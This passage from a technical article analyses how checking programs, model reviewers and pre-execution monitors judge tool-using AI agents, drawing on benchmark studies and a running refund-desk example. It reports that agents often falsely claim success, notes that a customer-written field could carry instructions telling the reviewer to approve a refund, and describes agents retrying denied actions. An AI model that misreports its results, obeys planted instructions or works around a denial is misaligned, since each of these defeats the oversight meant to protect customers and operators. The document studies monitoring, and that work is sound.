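Checking programs have improved too. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified, a new release with audited tasks and corrected answers. For some tasks, its program checks whether the browser sent a particular request to the website. This new check can reject valid work, because an agent can make the same change without using the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* had to adapt the evaluation because its agent works through programming interfaces.

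The original checks still reject some acceptable runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failed runs from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a confidence interval of 10% to 22%. On WebArena, 5 of the 23 audited failures (22%) were in fact acceptable runs. The 2025 counts give nearly the same rate, with 55 of the program's 229 failure verdicts (24%) contradicting the experts.

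Reviewers can help find these mistakes if they have enough evidence. In the same audit, two models reviewed the runs with and without screenshots. Codex found 14 wrongly rejected runs with screenshots and 8 without, while Claude found 10 with screenshots and 6 without.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) has people re-examine every run that the program failed. They give the most weight to the environment state and task records, then to screenshots, the results of actions and the final answer. They give the least weight to the agent's own notes, which can never override what the environment shows. Their corrections can only raise an agent's score, because they don't overturn wrong passes. In the 2025 data, this approach would have left the program's 17 wrong passes in place.

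### Spreadsheets, photo libraries and other desktop software

Programs do much better on desktop tasks whose results they can read directly. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, a program reads saved files, settings and internal databases. A task has 6.9 checks on average, such as whether a particular cell contains a formula, and the agent succeeds only if every check passes.

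To compare the methods, the team had human annotators, a model reviewer and the program each evaluate 120 completed runs. The reviewer and the program used the same checklist. The reviewer first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most relevant to each checklist item. It then looked at the screenshots from those steps and could request more. It had no direct access to the files or databases.

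| Agreement with people | Program | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist items | 97.3% | 92.2% |
| Whole tasks | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |

A difference of five points on items became fifteen points on tasks. If a method judges each item correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, it judges all n items of a task correctly with probability

aⁿ

If item errors were independent and any one of them made the task's verdict wrong, the program would judge 83% of tasks with 6.9 items correctly, and the reviewer 57%. The real figures are higher because errors can cluster in the same task, and because an error on one item doesn't change the task's verdict if the agent failed another item anyway. If the 120 tasks had the average number of items, the reviewer made about 65 item errors, which changed the verdict on 25 tasks, and the program made about 22, which changed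 the verdict on 7.

Wei and colleagues illustrate the reviewer's errors with runs that look right on screen. In one, the agent typed "alpha beta" into a single spreadsheet cell instead of putting the words in two adjacent cells. Because the grid lines are thin, the screenshot looks almost the same either way, but the program reads the exact contents of each cell. In another, an error message and a missing file showed that the run had failed, but a screenshot of the terminal shows only part of the log.

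The program had an advantage over the reviewer because the team had already corrected it on similar cases. They had run an agent on 450 simple calibration tasks and compared the program's verdicts with those of a model reviewer. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the team attributed 76 of these disagreements to errors in the program. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76.

In one calibration task, the agent had to import three photographs into the application darktable, tag them and rate them. The reviewer correctly passed all ten items. The state-check program marked the four items involving the tag as failed, because it looked for the tag in a database file where darktable no longer stores it.

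The calibration tasks were separate from the 120 test tasks, but they used much of the same checking code. Before the repairs, the program agreed with people on about 85% of the 120 tasks, only six percentage points more than the reviewer. More than half of its final lead therefore came from repairs that a model reviewer had helped identify. The team also applied the repair process to a random sample of finished benchmark tasks. If that sample included any of the 120, the final agreement figure is somewhat too high.

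The choice of tasks also favoured the program. The team set aside 17 tasks because no program could reliably check every requirement. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them. The 15-point difference is good evidence that a tested program does better than a reviewer with screenshots on tasks that suit programs, but it is little evidence about other tasks.

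### Progress over hundreds of steps

A check of the final state also doesn't show how far an agent got before it failed. *OSWorld-Pro* divides 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. An agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both produce no final file, so a check of that file would score both zero.

People labelled each step of the runs with its subgoal, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress or completed the subgoal. The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered the same questions from the full run. The table shows its macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "yes" and "no" so that the rarer answer counts equally. The human column compares two people who labelled the runs independently.

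| Question about a step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The reviewer was close to human accuracy on completion but far below it on feasibility and progress. It rarely recognised that a subgoal was impossible, for example because a menu lacked the required option. It called subgoals infeasible 5.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% for people. Reasoning made this worse, as the same model without reasoning called subgoals infeasible 9.7% of the time. A reviewer with this tendency might fault a refund agent for correctly refusing a request that the policy doesn't allow.

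When judging whole runs, the reviewer correctly determined whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for the second person. However, the benchmark's main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, and tasks have 9.2 subgoals on average. If the reviewer's errors were independent, it would judge every subgoal in a task of that length correctly only 57% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, as it was for the desktop checklists. The published accuracy figure for whole tasks measures how well the reviewer estimates the share of subgoals completed, which is easier than judging every subgoal correctly. The reviewer's estimates were off by 7 percentage points on average, and the second person's by 4.

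### When the agent falsely claims success

An agent's confident closing message can make a reviewer more lenient. Advani took 50 failed customer-service runs in which the agent had admitted that it could not help, and had GPT-4o rewrite each closing message as a claim of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. As reviewers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs (24%) that had contained an explicit admission of failure. So if the refund tool had rejected the payment on A17, an agent that announced "your $85 is on its way" would be more likely to pass than one that admitted the problem.

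The main experiment had a similar result. It used 295 runs from τ²-bench, where a state check had determined whether each run succeeded. With every combination of model and prompt, reviewers usually gave honest failures a higher suspicion score than false successes. This is understandable, because an honest agent gives the reviewer evidence of its failure, but it means that reviewers are usually less suspicious of the failures that mislead the customer.

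Advani also estimates the share of false successes each method would find if it could send 10% of runs to a person. The simple word-pattern classifier would find 72%, and the best reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed, 13%.

Those two percentages come from test sets with very different shares of false successes. The share can be recovered from the published figures, because

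share of false successes = flag rate × precision / catch rate

The share of runs that are false successes is 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the reviewer and 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier. When 45% of runs are false successes, a perfect reviewer limited to flagging 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, and picking runs at random would find 10%. The reviewer's 13% is still poor, but the ratio of 72 to 13 greatly exaggerates the classifier's advantage. The AUROC figures, 0.64 for this reviewer and about 0.83 for the classifier, are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on how common false successes are.

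If the reviewers received the runs in Advani's format, which cut each tool result to 300 characters, they were missing some of the evidence. The labels also inherit any errors in τ²-bench's answer keys. The agent that correctly answered $708 when the key required "1628" would be labeled a failure, and a reviewer that accepted that answer would be right despite the label.

In a second experiment, on AppWorld, older coding agents had to report whether they had succeeded. They claimed success in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded a verdict. Three reviewers did little better than chance, or worse, at telling these runs from the failed runs in which the agent reported failure. But the reviewers saw only the names of the tool calls, not their arguments or results. Every run in their test had failed, so the correct verdict was always the same, and this part of the study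 doesn't measure how often reviewers accept a false claim.

### Agreement without human labels

Some studies compare a reviewer only with a program. High agreement can then mean very little, as the kappa of 0.09 in *AgentLTL* shows. Agents in that experiment answered questions about where functions or classes are defined in 16 software projects. The program accepted an answer if every identifier, file path and number in it appeared in a tool result, while the reviewer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged whether the results supported every factual claim.

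The two acceptance rates and the 77.6% agreement also determine how often each combination of verdicts occurred.

| | Rule accepts | Rule rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Reviewer rejects | 18.4% | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Total | 20.9% | 79.1% | 100% |

Nearly all of the agreement comes from answers that both the reviewer and the rule rejected. About six in ten of the answers the reviewer accepted had broken the rule, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the reviewer treats following the rule as necessary but not sufficient.

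The rule and the reviewer measure different things. A refusal that names no function or file passes the rule automatically, even if it wrongly claims that the tools found nothing. An agent might also combine a folder name from one result with a file name from another. The rule would reject the resulting path if it never appeared in full, but a reviewer could reasonably accept it. Nobody labelled by hand whether the tool results supported these answers, so the experiment can't show which method is more accurate.

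*TimeWarp* (2026) reports the opposite result. Nearly all its web tasks end in text, a number or a list that a program can compare with a reference answer, and the program's verdicts matched GPT-5.1's on 99.87% of runs. A reviewer can evidently match a program when it only has to compare an answer with a reference. But if the reference answer were wrong, both would probably make the same mistake, and their agreement would not reveal it.

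### What each method catches

The table shows how these differences apply to particular faults at the refund desk. It covers the case where the program compares the final orders and payments with the correct ones, and the reviewer reads the whole run but can't query the database.

| Fault | Program | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| $85 refund without the eligibility check | Misses it | Can catch it |
| Invented promise that a courier will come | Misses it | Can catch it, but may accept it |
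| $100 refund when the desk authorised $85 | Catches it | Can catch it |
| $85 refund on another customer's order | Catches it | Can catch it |
| Payment that fails after the tool returns "ok" | Catches it | Misses it |
| Refund based on a wrong delivery date in the company's records | Misses it | Misses it |

In the first two rows, the fault is in the procedure or the reply, and the payment records are correct. Such faults are common in practice, as the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found on τ-bench show. A reviewer can also notice things that are hard to express as a rule, such as a rude tone or a customer's reluctance to agree to a charge. But a reviewer can miss faults even when it has all the evidence, as Mohammadi's step-checker did with most of the invented promises.

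The failed payment is the reverse case, because the run looks the same as a successful refund. The two-word spreadsheet cell is a milder version of this problem, because a screenshot contains only a little evidence of the fault.

The last row is the hardest to deal with. Suppose the return window has closed, but the company's records give a later delivery date than the true one. The eligibility tool authorises the refund, the reviewer sees a valid authorisation, and a program that calculates the required refund from the same records arrives at $85. Only someone with outside evidence, such as the courier's delivery log, would notice the error. The reviewer and the program will also both miss a fault if they rely on the same misreading of the company's policy.

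Reviewers can also recognise a valid answer in unexpected words or a valid route that the task's author didn't think of. The WebArena program's main weakness was that it rejected such work. But the same flexibility can lead a reviewer to accept errors that matter. Rosset and colleagues designed their reviewer assuming that most users would forgive an agent that rounds $5.95 to $6, which is sensible for a shopping question but not for a refund.

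Where a reviewer model and a checking program are both available, a company could approve only the runs that both pass. On WebArena, this would have approved at most 17 of the 191 failed runs, because the program passed no more than that. It would also have rejected at least 55 of the 119 successful runs. For many live tasks, nobody has written a program to check the outcome, so the only options are a reviewer model, a person or no check.

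## Reviewers that can inspect the environment

A reviewer model with its own tools can query the database, open the file that the agent edited or repeat a web search before it decides, so it doesn't have to rely on the record of the run. Wei and colleagues' reviewer misjudged a spreadsheet from a screenshot, but it could have read the cells if it had been able to open the file.

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced this kind of reviewer in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, first released in October 2024. They used it to judge three programming agents on 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the reviewer's verdicts matched human ones about 90% of the time, compared with 60–70% for an ordinary model reviewer, and that it cost about $31, while human evaluation cost about $1,300. Programming is a favourable case because a reviewer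 can open the finished files and check them against each requirement. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) raises doubts about how well the approach works for other kinds of tasks.

### Checking the $100 refund

Suppose the agent has refunded $100 on order A17 and told the customer that $85 is on its way. The reviewer has the request, the reply and permission to read the desk's records. A good review might go like this:

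1. The reviewer notes what the reply claims, which is a refund of $85 on A17.
2. It queries the payment record for A17 and finds one completed refund of $100.
3. It looks up the order total ($100) and the policy for the item (a 15% fee), and calculates that the refund should have been $85.
4. It lists all other refunds that the agent issued during the conversation and finds none.
5. It reports that the agent overpaid by $15 and misinformed the customer.

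A reviewer with the full trajectory could have caught this overpayment without a query, because the tool call contains the amount. The query is more useful when the trajectory is misleading. If the payment had failed after the tool returned "ok", the reviewer would find no completed refund in step 2. The reviewer could also search the courier bookings for a collection at the customer's address, and an empty result would be good evidence that the agent made up the collection it promised.

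The reviewer sees only what it looks up, so if it skipped step 4, it would miss a second refund on a stranger's order. Unlike a state check, the reviewer works out what the state should be and which records to read. This lets it handle a request that nobody has written a check for, but it may choose the wrong queries.

### How much tools helped in AJ-Bench

*AJ-Bench* measures how much this access improves reviewers' verdicts. It has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories, each labeled as a success or failure. They cover three areas: search (61 tasks, 183 trajectories), folders of files or a PostgreSQL database (42 tasks, 229 trajectories), and PowerPoint, Word or Excel (52 tasks, 104 trajectories).

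For search tasks, the reviewer has a web browser. In one example from *AJ-Bench*, an agent gives 9 August 2025 as the date of the latest version of a technical report. A reviewer without tools can't check the date, while one with a browser opens the report's page and finds that the latest version is dated 19 September.

For the other tasks, the benchmark's software rebuilds the final state by replaying the agent's recorded actions in order in a fresh environment. The reviewer can then inspect the result. One agent had to move a picture to the right side of a slide. The reviewer looked up the picture's position before and after the move, calculated the slide's centre, and passed the run because the whole picture was now to the right of that centre.

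Programs assigned the labels for the file, database and office tasks, and people then checked them. People also labelled the search runs, except for the 27 "wide" runs, which ask for many items at once. Six models voted on the labels for those 27 runs.

The main experiment compared two models with and without tools. The table shows their F1 scores, averaged over three repetitions, and the last column shows the best reviewer without tools. *AJ-Bench* counts a successful run as the positive case, so F1 here measures how well a reviewer identifies successful runs.

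| Area (trajectories) | GPT-5 mini, without → with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, without → with tools | Gemini 3 Pro, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search (27) | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 | 72.7 |
| Deep search (156) | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 | 81.3 |
| Files (129) | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 | 75.7 |
| PostgreSQL (100) | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 | 73.2 |
| PowerPoint (42) | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 | 76.1 |
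| Word (24) | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 | 72.1 |
| Excel (38) | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 | 74.3 |
| **Average** | **59.0 → 72.4** | **64.5 → 77.3** | **75.1** |

Tools raised the average by about 13 points for both models. The average weights every row equally, so the 104 office runs account for three sevenths of it. If every trajectory counted equally, the gain would be about 10 points for GPT-5 mini and 14 for DeepSeek.

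In *AJ-Bench*, Gemini 3 Pro without tools had a higher average score than GPT-5 mini with them. It also scored higher than both tool-using reviewers on files and PostgreSQL, the two areas where a reviewer can query the state most directly. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that its tool-using reviewers consistently outperform the best reviewers without tools. Gemini 3 Pro might have scored higher still with tools, but *AJ-Bench* did not test this.

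Tools generally helped most in office software, with gains of 9 to 31 points, and least on PostgreSQL, with gains of 2 and 6 points. One exception is DeepSeek's gain of 19 points on deep search, which exceeds the gains on Word and Excel. The PostgreSQL gains were probably small because reviewers without tools already had useful evidence. The record of a database run contains the commands the agent sent, and a capable model can often infer from them what the tables now hold. The record of the slide task is a list of mouse clicks and drags with screen coordinates, which reveals very little about the slide.

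### Fewer false alarms, but many missed faults

F1 is a poor measure of whether a reviewer's approval is evidence that a run is correct. By the published error rates, 47 of the 100 PostgreSQL runs were correct, so a program that approved every run would have an F1 of 64. On the office tasks, half the runs were correct, so the same program would score 67, which is higher than GPT-5 mini scored without tools on any of those tasks.

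The error rates give a clearer picture. Each cell shows the rate without tools and then with them.

| Area | GPT-5 mini: faulty runs passed | GPT-5 mini: correct runs flagged | DeepSeek: faulty runs passed | DeepSeek: correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 42% → 38% | 34% → 25% | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| PostgreSQL | 46% → 35% | 26% → 29% | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| PowerPoint | 14% → 16% | 67% → 29% | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
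| Word | 39% → 28% | 56% → 28% | 39% → 28% | 25% → 17% |
| Excel | 37% → 9% | 35% → 25% | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

DeepSeek improved on files and PowerPoint almost entirely by flagging fewer correct runs. With tools, it still passed about half of the faulty file runs and 57% of the faulty database runs. About 40% of the database runs it approved had failed, although it could have queried any table before deciding. The most encouraging result was for GPT-5 mini on Excel, where the share of faulty runs it passed fell from 37% to 9%, but this is based on only 19 faulty runs.

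On PostgreSQL, the 6-point gain in F1 understates how much tools helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate rose from 0.19 to 0.37, about as much as on Word or Excel. GPT-5 mini gained less on PostgreSQL than in any other area by either measure.

Tools may not fully explain the lower false-alarm rates, because the prompts also differed. In the office tasks, the tool-using reviewer had instructions to focus on the main goal, accept any route to the right result and overlook minor issues along the way. The reviewer without tools had a much shorter prompt that lacked these instructions. The instructions alone would probably lead a reviewer to flag fewer correct runs.

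The samples are also small. *AJ-Bench* gives confidence intervals, but they come from reviewing the same trajectories three times, so they don't reflect how much the results would vary with a different set of 24 Word runs. Even these intervals overlap between reviews with and without tools for GPT-5 mini on PostgreSQL.

Because reviews with tools cost much more, the team tested four further models on only three areas: wide search, files and PowerPoint. Tools raised the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on files, where the score fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

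### Why reviewers with tools still make mistakes

*AJ-Bench* sorts DeepSeek's errors by cause. On files and PostgreSQL, DeepSeek rarely omitted a tool call or chose the wrong tool. In more than 90% of its errors, it misread what the tool returned or drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence.

In one task, an agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The reviewer compared the files' contents, found seven duplicate pairs and confirmed that one file from each pair had not moved. It considered the strict reading of the task, under which the run had failed, but called the agent's reading "defensible" and passed the run. More access to the files wouldn't have helped, because the reviewer had already located every file.

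In another task, the agent had to fix a bug in a program by changing one number in one layer of a neural network, but it edited something else. The reviewer read the whole file, including the faulty line, but then traced the effects of the agent's edit and did not check whether that layer's dimensions were right. A reviewer at the refund desk could make the same mistake by checking every detail of the refund on A17 when the fault is in another customer's order.

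In a third case, the agent was supposed to rename a file to "answer.html". The reviewer searched for that file and correctly reported that it didn't exist, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The team suspects that the reviewer reached its output limit before it could state its verdict or that the surrounding program read the wrong part of its answer. A company could reduce this risk by treating a missing or unclear verdict as a failure.

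More reasoning before each decision did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini averaged 72.4 with low reasoning effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high. DeepSeek scored 77.3 without step-by-step reasoning and 77.1 with it. But letting DeepSeek interact with the environment for more turns raised its F1 in every area where the team tried it. The first few extra turns produced the largest gains, and PowerPoint and Word benefited most. A reviewer limited to one or two looks at a long document may never reach the page with the fault.

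The program that runs the reviewer also affects its scores. Switching to ReAct, a framework that makes the model write out its reasoning before each action, raised DeepSeek's score on PowerPoint from 83.1 to 95.2. It lowered GPT-5 mini's score on wide search to 51.1, below its score without tools.

### Giving the reviewer the database changes

A developer can save the reviewer much of the searching by giving it the relevant evidence. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a program compares the database before and after each run and gives the differences to the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewer also receives the conversation, the images, every tool call with its result, and a list of conditions for success. It is instructed to trust the tool results and the database, but never the agent's own claims. It judges five criteria separately: whether the agent carried out the main action, got every detail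 right, used its tools validly, avoided side effects, and gave accurate information. A run passes only if it meets all five.

To test this design, three people with experience in building tool-using agents labelled the same 100 runs without seeing the reviewer's verdicts. Each pair of labellers agreed on 89% of the runs on average. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.78. By majority vote, 44 runs passed and 56 failed. The team compared these labels with the verdicts of four models.

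| Reviewer | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Faulty runs passed (of 56) | Correct runs flagged (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.71 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 2 | 18 |

Qwen's verdicts matched people's slightly more often than Claude's did, but Qwen passed five times as many faulty runs. Someone running a refund desk would probably prefer Claude and accept the extra false alarms. Claude missed two of 56 faulty runs, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 12%. The team chose Claude as its default reviewer partly because of these results, so Claude may do a little worse on new runs.

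Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also tested in *AJ-Bench*, where its F1 on the file tasks was 63 with tools. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, its F1 by the same definition works out at 82. The share of correct runs is almost the same in both tests (45% and 44%), so the difference doesn't come from the mix of runs. Reviewers may interpret a complete list of changes better than they search for changes themselves. But the tasks also differed, and *MM-ToolSandBox* gave reviewers conditions for success that state much of what reviewers in *AJ-Bench* had to infer from the request. *MM-ToolSandBox* doesn't test the list without those conditions. A working refund desk could easily produce the list, but usually not the conditions.

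The human annotators received the same material as the reviewer, including the database changes, so that any disagreement would come from judgment and not from missing evidence. The agreement figures are therefore a fair measure of how well the reviewer interprets its evidence, but they don't measure whether that evidence was sufficient, because the annotators would also miss a fault that left no trace in the material.

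*MM-ToolSandBox* also uses a program to score how closely the final database matches the expected changes. Among runs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, the reviewer marked 52% of GPT-5.4's and 48% of Claude Opus 4.5's as failures. The program gives partial credit, so some of these runs have a wrong name or an extra entry in the database. In others, the agent ignored an instruction or gave the user false information. Some of the failure verdicts are presumably false alarms, since this reviewer flagged 12 of the 44 correct runs in the human study.

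### When the state is no longer what the agent left

A reviewer that queries a live database sees its contents at the time of the query. If an employee notices the $100 refund on A17 and recovers the extra $15 before the review, the balance will show $85, and a reviewer that reads only the balance would pass the agent. A reviewer might also flag a correct run. If the agent refunded A17 correctly and the reviewer repeats the eligibility check, the tool will report that the order is not eligible, because the agent has already refunded it. To avoid both errors, the desk would need a log of changes or a copy of the relevant records from before and after each run.

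Replay avoids the problem of later changes, but it reproduces the final state only if the starting state is the same and every action has the same effect the second time. *AJ-Bench* therefore excludes searches for prices or other details that change quickly, as well as office tasks with unpredictable pop-up windows. It keeps only office tasks whose final state was the same after repeated runs. Its scores come from tasks that suit replay, and reviewers may do worse on other tasks.

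Replay works poorly for payments. Repeating the refund call on the live system could pay the customer twice, so the desk would have to replay it on a copy with a simulated payment service. If the bank rejected the original payment but the simulated service accepts the replayed one, the reviewer will find a completed refund that the customer never received. To learn whether the customer was paid, the reviewer would have to check the real payment record, because the replay shows only what the agent's calls would normally do.

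A reviewer can also change what it is inspecting. In *AJ-Bench*'s office tasks, the reviewer can click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts, because it needs some of these actions to look around a document. On the slide task, the reviewer clicked the picture to check its position, and an accidental drag would have moved the picture. Each review uses a separate copy, so a slip can't damage the user's file, but it can change the evidence the reviewer is judging. A reviewer with live access at a refund desk might pay out real money if it called the refund tool to check whether an order was still refundable.

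Read-only access prevents such accidents, but it doesn't protect the reviewer from instructions in the text it reads. Customers write some of the fields in an order record, and a dishonest customer could use a delivery note to tell the reviewer to approve the refund. Anthropic keeps tool results away from its auto mode classifier for this reason. A reviewer that queries the database gets better evidence but loses that protection.

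## Reviewing an action before it is carried out

Some developers have the reviewer judge a tool call before the program runs it, because some actions, such as paying the wrong customer or deleting files with no backup, may be impossible to undo. The reviewer can then stop the $100 refund on A17, but it has no result, payment record or final reply to inspect, and it can't catch a payment that the bank rejects an hour later.

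The records can also change between approval and execution. Suppose the reviewer approves an $85 refund, and a warehouse employee then notes that the item came back damaged, which lowers the authorised amount to $60. The refund tool accepts any amount up to the order total, so it pays $85, although the approval was correct when the reviewer gave it. To prevent this, the payment program would have to check the current authorisation at the moment it pays. Ordinary code should do this check, because another model review would take seconds, during which the records could change again.

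### From proposal to execution

With pre-execution review, the $100 refund might go like this:

1. The agent proposes refund(order = "A17", amount = 100), and the program holds the call.
2. The reviewer compares the call with the eligibility result and rejects it, because the desk authorised $85.
3. The program sends the reviewer's reason back to the agent.
4. The agent proposes the same call with an amount of 85.
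5. The reviewer approves, and the program runs the call.

In step 2, the program may need a probability rather than a plain yes or no. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), a model answers whether an action should run now, and the program blocks the action if the model's probability for "no" reaches a threshold. The developers chose this threshold using a calibration set. Lowering it blocks more faulty actions but also more correct ones.

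The feedback in step 3 lets an agent recover from a mistake, but it also lets the agent submit new versions of a faulty call until one is approved. If a reviewer catches 90% of faulty calls and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three versions will get at least one through 27% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a reviewer that rejects one version will often reject a similar one. Developers still limit the number of attempts. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the reviewer in Codex, the program interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Claude Code turns to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

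Codex also instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse. If the reviewer runs out of time, the program reports this to the agent separately from a denial, because a missing verdict is not evidence that the action is unsafe.

### Apple's Reinforced Agent

*Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) tested this kind of loop at Apple. The agent was always GPT-4o, and the reviewers were GPT-4o, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better in both roles.

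One of the two benchmarks was BFCL, where the agent answers a single request with one or more tool calls, or with none if no tool fits. With GPT-4o as the reviewer, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.6% on requests that no tool fits, and from 90.9% to 91.4% on the other requests.

The reviewer often rejected valid tool calls as incomplete because they had no results, even though the calls had not run yet. This caused redundant rounds of review in 23% of cases. Ta and colleagues reduced that to 8% by adding an instruction that a tool call is complete without a result or an explanation to the user. A reviewer prompt written for finished runs can therefore fail when developers use it to review actions before execution.

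The next version of the prompt asked the reviewer to read the agent's response charitably. With this version, accuracy on requests that no tool fits dropped to 84.6% in the full results, slightly below the agent's accuracy without a reviewer. A separate experiment in the paper gives 90.4% for what appears to be the same combination of models and prompt, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

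The other benchmark was τ²-bench, with GPT-4o as the reviewer. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Setup | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 42.0 | 62.9 | 41.2 | 48.7 |
| Feedback loop, general prompt | 40.7 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Feedback loop, prompt written for τ²-bench | 40.7 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 52.9 |
| Reviewer grades five candidates, prompt written for τ²-bench | 46.7 | 65.8 | 48.8 | 53.8 |

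The paper's main result is the rise from 48.7% to 55.8%, which comes entirely from telecom. Results in the other two domains fell slightly. Ta and colleagues don't explain why telecom benefited so much. A refund desk most closely resembles the retail domain, where the feedback loop didn't help.

The last row describes a different method, in which the agent writes five candidate responses, the reviewer scores each from 0 to 1, and the program uses the one with the highest score. This raised results in all three domains by 3 to 8 points. The agent never revises a response, so a mistaken objection can't lead it to replace a correct tool call with a wrong one, but the reviewer can still give a worse candidate the highest score.

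With the feedback loop, policy violations fell from 31% of failures to 18%. In one airline example, the reviewer stopped the agent from booking a flight before it had checked for free seats. But the share of failures caused by saying too much rose from 10% to 27%, because the reviewer kept objecting to responses that contained only a tool call. Since there were fewer failures overall, the number of these failures roughly doubled.

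Review also took time. The average τ²-bench conversation went from 159 to 384 seconds, and the average BFCL request from 1.3 to 7.9 seconds.

### The break-even rule

A reviewer can turn wrong calls into right ones and right calls into wrong ones. Let a be the agent's accuracy without review, h the share of its errors that review fixes, and g the share of its correct calls that review breaks. Accuracy with review is

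a′ = a(1 − g) + (1 − a)h

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)h is greater than a·g, which means

h / g > a / (1 − a)

If an agent is right half the time, review helps when the share of errors it fixes is larger than the share of correct calls it breaks. At 90% accuracy, the share of errors fixed must be more than nine times the share of correct calls broken, and at 99% accuracy, more than 99 times. A more accurate agent makes more correct calls that a reviewer could break, so a reviewer that helps a weak agent may harm a strong one.

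Ta and colleagues report a "helpfulness" of 36.8% and a "harmfulness" of 11.7% for o3-mini on BFCL, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. Their abstract defines helpfulness as the share of errors that review fixes and harmfulness as the share of correct responses that it breaks. If the figures follow those definitions, review would help only an agent with an accuracy below 76%. For every 100 calls by an agent with 90% accuracy, review would fix 3.7 wrong calls and break 10.5 correct ones, lowering accuracy to 83%.

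But the paper reports that accuracy rose with this reviewer, to 91.8% on requests that fit a tool and 91.0% on the rest. Those results are incompatible with the definition in the abstract. If review made 11.7% of correct calls wrong, even an agent that was always right would score only 88.3%.

The paper's section on evaluation metrics defines the same two figures as shares of all test cases, which can't be right either, because the reviewer can't have corrected errors in 36.8% of cases when the agent was wrong in only 9–15% of them. The appendix doesn't resolve this. The figures would fit if they were shares of the cases in which the reviewer objected, but that is a guess. Until the denominator is known, a developer can't use the 3.1-to-1 ratio to decide whether to add the reviewer.

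Both h and g also depend on how the agent responds to objections. If the reviewer has catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, and the agent responds to an objection by repairing a share r of its faulty calls and spoiling a share s of its correct ones, then

h = c·r and g = f·s

Suppose a reviewer flags 75% of faulty calls and 10% of correct ones, and 90% of the agent's calls are correct before review. If the agent repairs flagged faulty calls at the same rate as it spoils flagged correct ones, then h/g, the share of all faulty calls repaired divided by the share of all correct calls spoiled, is 7.5. This is below the break-even value of 9, so review lowers accuracy. If the agent instead repairs 80% of the flagged faulty calls and spoils 40% of the flagged correct ones, the ratio is 15 and accuracy rises by 2.4 percentage points. A mediocre reviewer is therefore much more useful when the agent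 can defend its correct calls.

The rule counts every error equally, and a company may not. For its own code-review agent, OpenAI uses an expression for when a finding is worth showing to a programmer:

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a flag on a refund saves $15 if it is right, costs $2 of an employee's time to check, and costs another $5 in delay if it is wrong. Checking flags then saves money on average if more than 35% of them are right. In the earlier example, a reviewer with these same error rates had a precision of 65% when 20 of 100 runs were faulty, but 28% when 20 of 400 were. Its flags would therefore be worth checking in the first case but not in the second.

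### One action or a whole plan

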